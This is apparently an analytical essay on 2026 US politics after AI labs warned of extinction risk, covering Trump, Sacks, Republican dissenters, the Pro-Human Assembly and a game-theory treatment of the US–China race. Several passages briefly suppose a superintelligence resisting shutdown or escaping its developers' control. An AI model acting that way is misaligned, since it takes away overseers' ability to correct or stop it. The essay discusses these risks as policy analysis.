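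Trump's account of the companies' motives was nearly the opposite of Cruz's. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A company cannot expect to profit from rules that would bankrupt it, so Trump and Cruz cannot both be right about the same rules. Trump found the request suspicious because it would cost the companies so much, while the Savage Minds essayist thought the cost showed that the executives were sincere. The essayist also pointed out that Elon Musk, who had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" in February, now wrote "Dario is right". Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until 2027 over safety concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times. Musk's agreement is weaker evidence of sincerity than Altman's delay, because Musk gave up very little by agreeing.

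A commercial motive is more plausible for a chief executive than for a researcher who resigns. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, but in November he pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. The pledge doesn't guarantee that he will donate it, but it would be an odd one to make if he hoped to profit from the alarm. Scott complained instead that researchers with families shouldn't build something that is going to kill them, which is much the same reason Coxon had resigned.

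Even if Anthropic's share sale were proven to have motivated Amodei's warnings, that would not make him wrong about the danger. Trump has an interest in AI too, which does not make him wrong either. The New Republic reported from his 2026 financial disclosures that he had spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and other technology companies, and Basu thought that he had come to regard the AI boom as his own achievement.

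Many people on the left distrust the companies as much as Cruz does, but they usually conclude that the government should regulate them more. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said that nobody could really trust "these self-interested billionaires", but that people should still believe them when they say their technology is dangerous, and should demand strict rules. The two sides also disagreed about what the companies had asked for. Cruz heard them asking to "put the government in charge of everything", while Truthout complained that they wanted to regulate themselves. Amodei's essay gave some support to both readings, since he wanted the labs to agree on standards among themselves with the government's help.

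### Sacks's argument that worried companies can stop by themselves

By September, David Sacks had left his job as Trump's AI adviser and was co-chairing the president's council of advisers on science and technology. He had often been scathing about the warnings, which he blamed on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. But the argument he posted on X after Amodei's essay was more careful than Trump's. If the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough, he wrote, he supported their "decision to be responsible", but they should "stop pretending" that they needed anyone else's permission. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", and of wanting an official approval process that would replace product liability, the law that lets people injured by a faulty product sue its maker.

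Sacks thought the companies' real fear was lawsuits. He wrote that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. On this view, the law already gives a company a strong reason to hold back a dangerous model. A company with a regulator's approval could tell a court that it had done everything the government required, and might pay less in damages.

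Part of this is hard to answer, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to train the much more powerful model it mentioned on the day Coxon resigned, and a company that expects its product to endanger everyone ought to explain why it continues. The labs say that stopping alone would achieve little because their rivals would carry on. Sacks did not address this in the posts the Los Angeles Times quoted. If only a joint slowdown would work, the companies probably do need permission, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output.

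Sacks was right that such an agreement would look a lot like a cartel. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the leading companies would keep their lead. The best protection against abuse would be to have outsiders check what the companies had agreed and why. Amodei had offered to admit outside evaluators, but they would be checking Anthropic's safety practices, so someone else would have to check the effect on competition.

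Product liability works reasonably well for harm that a company can pay for. It works less well for the botnet Amodei described, because few companies could pay for so much damage. It would be no use after human extinction, because nobody would be alive to bring a lawsuit. Sacks's example was a cyberattack, and he may have thought that nothing worse was likely.

Sacks's argument is also inconsistent with Trump's. A company faces massive liability only if its product can do massive damage, so Sacks had to accept that AI could enable a serious attack. At about the same time, Trump was telling the public that "all other things bad" about AI were a hoax.

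### The attack on effective altruism

Some of Trump's allies focused more on the people who gave the warnings than on the warnings themselves. The Defense Department, which had been in dispute with Anthropic since February, promised "Americanism, not effective altruism" in a graphic it posted on X. About a week later, a memo on the same theme began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that the memo's author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House.

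The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it valued "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and "possible machine minds over Americans". The mention of shrimp referred to some members' interest in whether the animals are conscious. The adviser listed Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who had built the movement's network. Daniela is Anthropic's president, and her husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the memo presented these ties as evidence against the company. The adviser also mentioned abortion, veganism and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, without directly connecting any of them to Amodei.

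Anthropic's leaders deny belonging to the movement. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles for the company's models, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization", and Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member. These denials are compatible with much of the memo, because people can reject a label and still have relatives, colleagues and early supporters who accept it.

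The ties may explain how some researchers came to worry about extinction, but they do not show that the worry is mistaken. They also explain little about Musk, who had been attacking Anthropic seven months earlier. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for a slowdown, but Trump's allies concentrated on Amodei. Sources told Curi and Caputo that the allies considered him an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against him meeting the president because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

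The memo had advantages as a party cue, because most voters can decide whether they like people who worry about shrimp, even though few can judge whether anyone knows how to control a superintelligence. The movement has Democratic critics too. One donor told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and was just as harsh about their views on AI safety. The donor had invested in an AI company, so the donor's motives are open to the same suspicion.

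### Divisions inside the administration

Trump's officials disagreed about regulating AI. According to an Atlantic account summarised in Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, seemed open to regulation, while his Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted the government to stay out of the way. That openness could mean very little, and the account does not show that Wiles or Bessent believed the extinction warnings. Raw Story also mentioned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's break with Anthropic, but that dispute reveals little about his view of safety rules.

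The disagreement was at least four months old. In May, Trump was about to sign an executive order on AI when Sacks and others intervened to stop it, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #170*. He signed a different or revised order in June. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that it created a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them. The order provided some oversight, which some officials had wanted, but those who opposed compulsion kept it voluntary.

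Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that American officials held their first dialogue on AI with China in late September, while the president was publicly rejecting guardrails. In November Bessent was still at odds with Lutnick's Commerce Department, this time over chips. He said he was frustrated by its delays in restricting some exports to China, according to an Associated Press report cited in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

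### Whether Trump changed his mind

On 21 November, jacquesthibs (2026) posted *Trump on superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The post's full title quoted Trump as saying of superintelligence, "It may be too super." The post reported that Trump had met Xi in Shenzhen and told reporters the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. This looks like a reversal, because Trump had said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president, but his statements in between suggest a smaller change.

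Before his September summit with Xi, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two leaders nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. On 26 September Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and again compared the fear of AI to global warming and the Russia investigation. He also said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI, because a country in the lead should not open its work to others, according to an Al Jazeera report, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he signed an accord with voluntary commitments for AI companies.

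He also ordered federal agencies that day to call AI "Super Intelligence". His later praise of Super Intelligence therefore referred to AI in general, including existing chatbots, and should not be read as support for building the machines that the researchers fear. *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*, an essay in Talking Points Memo, argued that the new name makes the danger seem normal, because people stop asking whether to build superintelligence and ask only how to win the race. White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the name should reflect the technology's "full promise and opportunities".

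Trump remained as enthusiastic as ever about superintelligence through October and early November. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to keep America leading the world, and on 27 October he promised to ban the term "AI" from official documents, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). On 5 November, two days after his party lost the midterms, he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and that only "foolish leadership" would refuse the riches it brought, according to The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*.

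Trump's tone changed in Shenzhen on 19 November, when he told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit, before meeting Xi, that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that required careful management. In the same speech he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). When he announced the joint guardrails the next day, he also stressed that the US had to stay competitive with China and that he favoured building data centres at home (Townhall's *Trump Touts Asia Wins As Rubio Fires Back at ‘Absurd’ Criticism*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump holds White House news conference after meeting Xi and Putin* (2026) still described him as "staunchly opposed to domestic restrictions".

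Officials described only one specific guardrail, and it was narrow. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that neither government had put this in a written statement, and jacquesthibs found little more detail in China's short record of the meeting. Such a rule might stop a commander from relying too heavily on a machine's advice, but it would not help people switch off a superintelligence that was resisting them.

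Trump had also talked about being careful before. Smith (2025) recalled in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* that in a 2024 conversation with the YouTuber Logan Paul, Trump said a deepfake might start a nuclear war and that "we have to be very careful" with AI. In September he had mentioned possible safeguards in Ireland, and in the later post about global warming he promised to proceed carefully and let the Justice Department step in if necessary. His remark "It may be too super" could have been a joke about his own name for the technology.

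Trump's position changed most clearly on China, where he went from preferring not to cooperate on AI to announcing guardrails with Xi. He did not withdraw the word "hoax" or accept binding rules for American companies. The election is unlikely to have caused the change, because he was still praising AI without reservation two days after it. Diplomacy is a better explanation than a new belief in the researchers' warnings, because he became more cautious only around his meeting with Xi, who had already called for AI to remain under human control.

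## Republicans who took the warnings seriously and their alliances with Democrats

Some Republicans in Congress contradicted the president within days. More than a dozen told MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (18 September 2026). MS NOW reported that most of them thought the party should not adopt Trump's position, though they struggled to say what its position should be.

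Congress has roughly 270 Republicans, and Raw Story did not report how MS NOW chose the ones it interviewed or what it asked them. A reporter looking for dissenters could probably find a dozen in a group that large. The interviews are good evidence that some Republicans would disagree with Trump on AI under their own names, but they don't reliably show how many did.

The lawmakers also differed in how far they went. Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax," and added that anyone telling the president otherwise should look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Tillis had cast the only vote to keep the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, so he was not a habitual critic of the industry. He was also retiring from the Senate, so Trump could do little to punish him. Ralph Norman of South Carolina said only that he did not see the concerns as a hoax, and Jeff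 Van Drew of New Jersey said that lawmakers should not be "cavalier" about them. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could say either. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota commented on voters rather than on AI, calling Trump's stance "the least popular position in America".

Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress. House Democrats made a similar request in their letter to Speaker Mike Johnson, which no Republican signed. Johnson had already told CNN that he opposed "some sort of emergency session" to regulate AI, according to the NPR report *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (WKAR, 2026).

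### The reasons Republicans gave

John Kennedy of Louisiana came closest to the researchers' argument. He told MS NOW about "the Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like "an independent species" that does not share human values and no longer works for people. At the 2023 hearing he had worried about what people in the AI community might do, but by 2026 he was describing a danger from the machines themselves. The kill switch bill he offered that week responded directly to that danger. A kill switch would help with a faulty system, but perhaps not with a superintelligence that resisted being shut down.

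John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, was concerned about national security risks, including biological weapons. He said Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without hurting America's ability to stay ahead (The Korea Times, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). This concern does not require believing that AI might develop aims of its own, because people could misuse a system that did exactly what they told it.

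Since 2023 Josh Hawley of Missouri had added catastrophe to his reasons for regulating AI, while keeping the others. In the spring his main defence of the AI testing bill that he and Richard Blumenthal had introduced in 2025 was that it would help track national security risks, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The two senators also had a bill to protect children from chatbots. In the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Asked about legislation a few days later, he said that Congress needed to protect workers, children online and people threatened by data centres, and to make sure frontier models were "not going to blow up the internet and/or the world".

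Steve Bannon saw the companies themselves as the main problem. He told Axios that "the Oligarchs" were finally being forced to admit they had lied from the beginning about the dangers of racing ahead without safeguards. Senator Ted Cruz also distrusted the companies but concluded nearly the opposite, complaining of rent-seeking and treating the warnings as a request for favours. Cruz's reaction may have been the more common one among Republicans on Capitol Hill, whom Raw Story described on 23 September as distrusting the largest AI companies while seeming to trust the technology "innately". Populist distrust can therefore lead a Republican to support or oppose regulation, depending on whether the companies appear to want it.

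Religious conservatives objected on grounds that did not depend on any forecast. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, said that God gave people dominion over the planet, so technology should be a tool for people and not the other way round (The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026)). He feared mass unemployment because he believed in "the dignity of work". Evangelicals had been involved before the September warnings. Johnnie Moore, an early Trump supporter and adviser, signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence (Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*).

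More than a dozen Catholic bishops visited members of Congress on 16 September to ask for AI safeguards and protection for children online. Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning* reported that they were acting on an encyclical, a formal papal letter, in which Pope Leo XIV wrote about AI and human dignity. The bishops do not speak for either party, and a Republican who distrusted Dario Amodei could listen to them instead.

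Tim Burchett of Tennessee responded to Trump's claim that a strong president was enough of a guardrail by saying he did not want the country's safety to depend on who was president. Trump's admirers can accept this argument, since he will leave office and a Democrat may follow him. Of all the reasons Republicans gave, Burchett's is the most direct argument for a law, because someone worried about bioweapons or rogue machines might be content with a vigilant administration.

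Republicans in the states made a related complaint in early March, when 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to protest against officials who were pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon bills on the risks at leading AI labs (Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)). Their commitment is easier to believe than that of a congressman who told a reporter he was concerned, because they wrote six months before Coxon resigned and were defending actual bills. Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah told the Washington news site NOTUS that states could make mistakes but could also show the federal government how to regulate AI well.

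Ambition was probably another reason. In a memo that NOTUS obtained, a Republican strategist named Fay advised the party's candidates to show voters, especially young ones, that they "do not side with Big Tech". The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28* argued that Republicans who hoped to run for president in 2028 saw AI as a way to challenge Vice President Vance, the likely favourite and an optimist about technology. Its main example was Cruz, who told CNN soon after the warnings that they were "scary as hell" and that the country needed "substantially more regulation" of AI.

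Cruz's remarks to CNN are in tension with his complaints about rent-seeking that same season. He could hold both views if he wanted rules that the companies had not written, but he had earlier favoured a federal ban on state AI rules, and his desire for substantially more regulation was new. Ron DeSantis of Florida, another possible candidate, has a longer record of supporting regulation. In the spring he signed a law restricting data centres, and in August he banned a brand of licence plate reader from state highways because he feared a "surveillance state". His policies addressed privacy, electricity bills and the power of large companies, and would do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

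### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September, the day after Trump's hoax posts, Bannon and Bernie Sanders spoke from the same stage at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2025 statement, organised it. The coalition dated back at least to early January, when the institute invited about 90 people to a New Orleans hotel without telling them who else was coming, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressives who had once drafted Sanders to run for president, and commentators from Trump's movement. The secrecy may have helped, since nobody could decline because of who else was invited.

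The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute released on 4 March. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it, including Bannon, Yoshua Bengio, Susan Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Its preamble opposes a "race to replace", in which AI replaces people first as carers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions. A union leader can read this as a concern about employment, a pastor as one about human dignity, and Bengio as one about losing control of machines.

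The institute also polled the public on the declaration's principles. The most popular, that humanity must remain in control of AI, won 83% agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). A principle with such wide support is easy to sign but gives legislators little help in choosing between bills. The institute was also running an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which had Senate elections in 2026.

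WKAR reported an audience of nearly 300 for Sanders's speech, while the Future of Life Institute said the Assembly brought together more than 650 leaders and advocates, a figure that may include everyone who attended during the day. Axios reported beforehand that the programme included Coxon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and the Democrats Greg Casar and Alex Bores. It also included the head of a large teachers' union, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the leader of the National Association of Evangelicals and two Hollywood actors. Parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also attended. The guest list shows that the institute could bring together many kinds of people, but it is weaker evidence of an alliance inside Congress, because Bannon holds no office and Sanders, an independent, could not make commitments for the Democrats.

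Sanders and Bannon agreed most about who had too much power. Sanders complained that the public had "virtually no input" into AI's development. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", a word Sanders had been using for months. They differed more on extinction. Sanders talked about AI surpassing human intelligence and escaping control. Bannon had signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, but he told the audience, "We're not doomers," and complained about the companies' arrogance.

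Sanders and Bannon disagreed openly about China. Sanders wanted Trump and President Xi to negotiate a treaty pausing the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He would have stopped all chip sales to China and sent home Chinese nationals working in American labs. The two plans are hard to combine because a treaty would require each country to learn enough about the other's AI projects to check compliance, and a quarantine would cut off much of the contact needed to do that.

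The format did not require them to settle this. Bannon spoke directly after Sanders, and neither had to answer the other or agree on the text of a bill. Sanders called President Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing", while Bannon, in the remarks that Curi and WKAR quoted, attacked the companies and China but not Trump, his former boss.

Some participants also wanted the issue to help one party. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, told Axios she hoped Democratic politicians would promise to make safety as important as innovation, which she thought could "turn the tide" in the election. A Republican who shared her fears had reason not to help with that. Casar, who wanted a ban on systems too powerful for humans to control, was more hopeful, saying serious protections were closer than ever.

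### Agreeing on a danger and agreeing on a bill

In the same week as the MS NOW interviews, Kennedy told Fox News Digital that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything about AI, according to RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026). Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, then blocked Kennedy's kill switch bill. Kennedy was talking about Republican senators, while several of the people MS NOW quoted sit in the House, but the larger difference is that voting for a bill carries more political risk than telling a reporter that AI is dangerous. The remark may annoy the president briefly, but a lawmaker who votes for a bill has chosen which companies will pay and which agency will have power over them, and has given the next opponent something specific to attack.

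Thune's behaviour that week shows how weak the connection can be. On Saturday night, 12 September, hours after the chief executives endorsed a slowdown, he talked to Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, about a "path forward" for legislation they were working on. By Thursday RedState was reporting that he saw no urgency. He accused Democrats of politicising the subject and of holding up a bill that the Senate Commerce Committee had passed in 2024. He still said a bill was available, so he had not changed his mind about the threats. But he would not hurry for people he thought were campaigning.

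Politicians in both parties could also appear to agree because they used the word "guardrails", but they meant such different things by it that it was almost no help in predicting how they would vote. Johnson said he supported guardrails, but he thought companies should police their own safety. Thune wanted Congress to provide guardrails for the worst threats. Trump considered himself the guardrail, and Sanders wanted guardrails that included a permanent ban on superintelligence.

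Conservatives who believe in small government can find it hard to support AI regulation even when they share the fears behind it. *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a column in The Blaze, describes this difficulty. The columnist had opposed Sanders on health care and climate policy for more than a decade, but found that an article Sanders had written about AI could have been the columnist's own. Both feared mass unemployment, the loss of privacy and the power of technology companies. But the columnist was reluctant to call for new regulations, believing that sweeping ones usually create more problems than they solve, and complained that Sanders had demanded action from Congress without saying what it should do. In September, Sanders proposed a ban and a pause, which are among the most sweeping forms of regulation.

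Democrats were also divided. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who helps lead a group of moderate House members working on AI, told the Daily Herald that policy on technology was not "uniform among their coalition or among ours". Each party would have to settle its own differences as well as negotiate with the other.

These alliances are better at blocking proposals than at passing new laws. The senators who struck out the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 only had to agree to remove one provision. Supporters of a new law have to agree on what it covers, who enforces it, what the penalties are and whether states may go further. Agreement is easier when the proposal is small. Hawley and Blumenthal, for example, have kept working together on their testing bill, which Hawley called "pretty modest".

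Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat active on AI, told The Korea Times that several bills, including a kill switch bill, already had enough support to pass and that the obstacle was "very much a leadership issue". He may have been right about the House, where the Speaker largely decides what reaches the floor, but nobody could check his count while Johnson kept the bills from a vote. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, doubted that Congress could pass AI legislation, since it had not passed a budget. "So you think we're going to get AI done?" he asked. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. When that subject came up, Hawley said only, "All I can tell you is my own perspective on this."

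Some members of the coalition had already ruled out passing a difficult bill by attaching it to a popular one, as leaders often do. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, spoke at the Assembly and wanted Congress to protect children from both social media and AI. "We don't trade lives," she told Axios, saying that parents like her would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety.

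## The race with China as an argument for and against slowing down

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon wanted to restrain the same companies but had opposite plans for China, and the wider debate was similarly divided. President Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson cited the rivalry with China as their reason for refusing a slowdown, while Hillary Clinton cited it as a reason to approach Beijing. Dario Amodei wanted American companies to slow down while the government kept advanced chips out of China.

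### What the race argument assumes

The race argument against slowing down depends on four premises: China will keep developing AI at full speed whatever the US does, the leading country will gain a lasting advantage, a Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk of catastrophe from hurrying, and safety rules would slow American companies down. Most politicians who made the argument stated only one or two of these premises.

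Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina told Raw Story that the US did not need to slow down "because China's not slowing down". He wanted companies to direct their engineers towards safety instead, which assumes that they can make AI safe without taking longer to build it. Johnson said on 13 September, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," according to the Los Angeles Times. Amodei made a similar argument earlier in 2026, writing that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

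Trump asserted that the winner's advantage would last when he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* The usual reason for expecting a lasting advantage is recursive self-improvement. The Los Angeles Times reported a belief within the industry that the first company to master it would improve so fast that nobody could catch up. If that is right, a lead of a few months could decide the race. David Sacks said that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

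But recursive self-improvement is also the researchers' main reason for fearing that people will lose control of AI, a fear Trump was calling a hoax. To hold both views, he would have to expect machines powerful enough to settle a contest between two nuclear states yet easy to supervise. He may have meant something more modest, such as faster growth and better weapons, in which case the US could recover from finishing second.

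Johnson came closest to weighing a Chinese lead against the danger of AI itself. According to The Straits Times, he told CNN that the US would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate, and he called that "a threat to every single American". He also described the choice as national security "balanced with the immediate security of making sure the models are safe", but he did not say how likely he thought either disaster was.

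Even before the warnings, Republican leaders had acted on the premise that rules slow the US. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were considering using the annual defence bill to pre-empt state AI laws. Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies cannot stay ahead of China while obeying fifty sets of state rules. But some rules cause much more delay than others. A moratorium stops development altogether, a compulsory test before release might delay a model by weeks or months, and whistleblower protection causes no delay. Johnson's warning about China is therefore a serious objection to the pause that Sanders wanted, but a weak one to most of the bills that House members had written.

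Evan Greer of Fight for the Future rejected the whole argument, telling TechRadar that lobbyists had for more than a decade used "the boogeyman of China" to avoid regulation. This is a good reason to be suspicious, though a claim that lobbyists have repeated for years can become true when circumstances change.

### How Amodei used the same rivalry

Amodei agreed with Trump that China must not lead. In July he had said he mainly feared that authoritarian governments would build stronger models than the US and use them for "permanent military superiority" or to repress their own people, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. In his September essay, he wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

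Unlike Trump, he treated the American lead as time that the US could spend on safety. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reported that he acknowledged the lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down on their own. To lengthen it, he asked the government to withhold advanced chips, crack down on smuggling, and prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that he wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He thought these measures could widen the gap significantly over three to five years.

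Amodei also wanted to negotiate with China. According to The New Indian Express, he set out four levels of agreement, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One of the higher levels was a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modeled on SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet missiles.

Several critics thought Amodei was asking for incompatible things. The columnist in The New Indian Express complained that he wanted the US to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Both countries can slow down while the gap between them grows, so the difficulty is diplomatic rather than arithmetical. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told KPBS that the Chinese government would ask what cooperation on safety could look like while the US restricted its access to computing power. An embargo need not rule out a treaty, since the US signed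 the SALT agreements while restricting sales of technology to the Soviet bloc. But the two superpowers had roughly equal arsenals by then, whereas Amodei wanted to negotiate from a lead that he was trying to extend.

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run rival labs, endorsed the essay in general terms but did not address its proposals on China, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi*.

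Other critics doubted that a lead would settle much. Anthropic had published a paper with two scenarios for 2028, one in which the US and its allies keep a commanding lead and one in which they squander it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objected to the assumption that a short window would decide the contest. It also questioned why the date had moved to 2028, since Amodei had written in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027. A forecast can slip by a year and still be roughly right, but a government should know how firm a deadline is before giving up other goals to meet it.

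Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the US could not simply stop while China continued. But he asked how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would lead to military domination, when wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals and allies. He added that if AI did become powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, it is not obvious that the US would still control it. Amodei has himself warned about losing control of AI, so he would find this point hard to dismiss.

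Politicians justify the race between countries much as Samuel Marks explained the race between the labs, by pointing to "less responsible" competitors. The labs' problem is easier to solve because Congress can order every American company to slow down at once, but nobody can give such an order to both countries. A lab that also cites competition with China could still object to such a law.

### An illustrative calculation

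An example with invented numbers helps show where the two sides disagree. Suppose the US and China each choose whether to race or slow down. Each country scores 100 for winning, 50 for a shared lead and 0 for losing. A catastrophe scores −1000 for both. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both race, 5% if only one does, and 1% if neither does.

If both countries race, each has a 90% chance of a shared lead and a 10% chance of catastrophe, so its expected score is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1000, or −55. The table gives the American score for every combination, first with these risks and then with each risk divided by ten. China's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

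| Illustrative case | Score at risks of 10%, 5% and 1% | Score at risks of 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | −55 | 39.5 |
| US slows, China races | −50 | −5 |
| US races, China slows | 45 | 94.5 |
| Both slow | 39.5 | 48.95 |

When the risks are low, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China races, the US scores 39.5 by racing and −5 by slowing. If China slows, the US scores 94.5 by racing and 48.95 by slowing. Both countries therefore race, although both would do better if they slowed together, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

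When the risks are high, the best choice for the US depends on what China does. If China slows down, the US still does better by racing (45 versus 39.5). But if China races, the US does slightly better by slowing down, because a second racer would add so much danger that losing the race is preferable. With these numbers, Budd's premise that China will not slow down is a reason for the US to slow down alone.

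That result is sensitive to the assumed numbers. If losing to China scored −10 instead of 0, slowing alone would score −59.5 and racing would again be the better reply. If the risks stay in the same proportion and losing still scores 0, racing is always better when the danger from a joint race is below about 9%, and slowing is always better when it is above about 11%. Most people could not confidently say whether the real risk is above or below that range.

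At either level of risk, both countries do better if they both slow down than if they both race, so someone who thinks the danger is small can still want an agreement. But the agreement is harder to keep when the danger is small, because a country that secretly races while the other slows gains 45.55 points at the lower risks and only 5.5 at the higher ones. Johnson and Amodei can agree that China is a rival and still disagree about slowing down, because they differ over how large the risk is and whether anyone could enforce a deal. They may also differ over how bad it would be to lose the race.

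### Two models of a race

Researchers had studied such races long before the House discussed them. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much care to take, and taking more care slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the less careful it was, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The paper found that if each team chooses its best response to the others, the danger can grow with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much each would hate to see another win.

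"Racing to the Precipice" also found, surprisingly, that information about teams' progress can increase the danger. A team that knows a rival is close, whether ahead or behind, has a reason to cut corners, while a team with a large lead can be careful. Amodei's case for chip controls fits this finding, since a longer lead would give American labs more room for precautions. But the paper's finding that enmity between teams increases risk suggests a drawback to his language about China, because the more Americans fear a Chinese victory, the more risk they will accept to prevent one.

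*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. The paper assumes, as supporters of a race usually do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But a government that expects permanent defeat has a strong reason to attack or sabotage its rival first, and a system that could defeat a great power could also escape its developers' control. Even if one side won, it might hold so much power that democracy at home would not survive.

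Katzke and Futerman described the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather slow down if it were sure the other would, and races only out of fear. Neither case in the table is a trust dilemma, because in both the US gains by racing against a slower rival, but small changes to the values would produce one. With risks of 12%, 6% and 1.2%, and a loss scored at −20, the US scores 37.4 by slowing with China and 34 by racing ahead of it. Slowing alone scores −78.8, slightly worse than the −76 from a joint race. An agreement would then need much less enforcement, because neither side would want to break it as long as it believed the other was complying.

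*Racing to the Precipice* models teams that choose separately, while *The Manhattan Trap* considers whether governments can coordinate. In the first paper, Armstrong and his colleagues studied what happens when rivals know how capable the others are, but a government in a trust dilemma needs to know whether its rival is keeping a promise. Inspectors checking compliance would probably learn something about capability too, so an agreement might create some of the danger that Armstrong's model describes.

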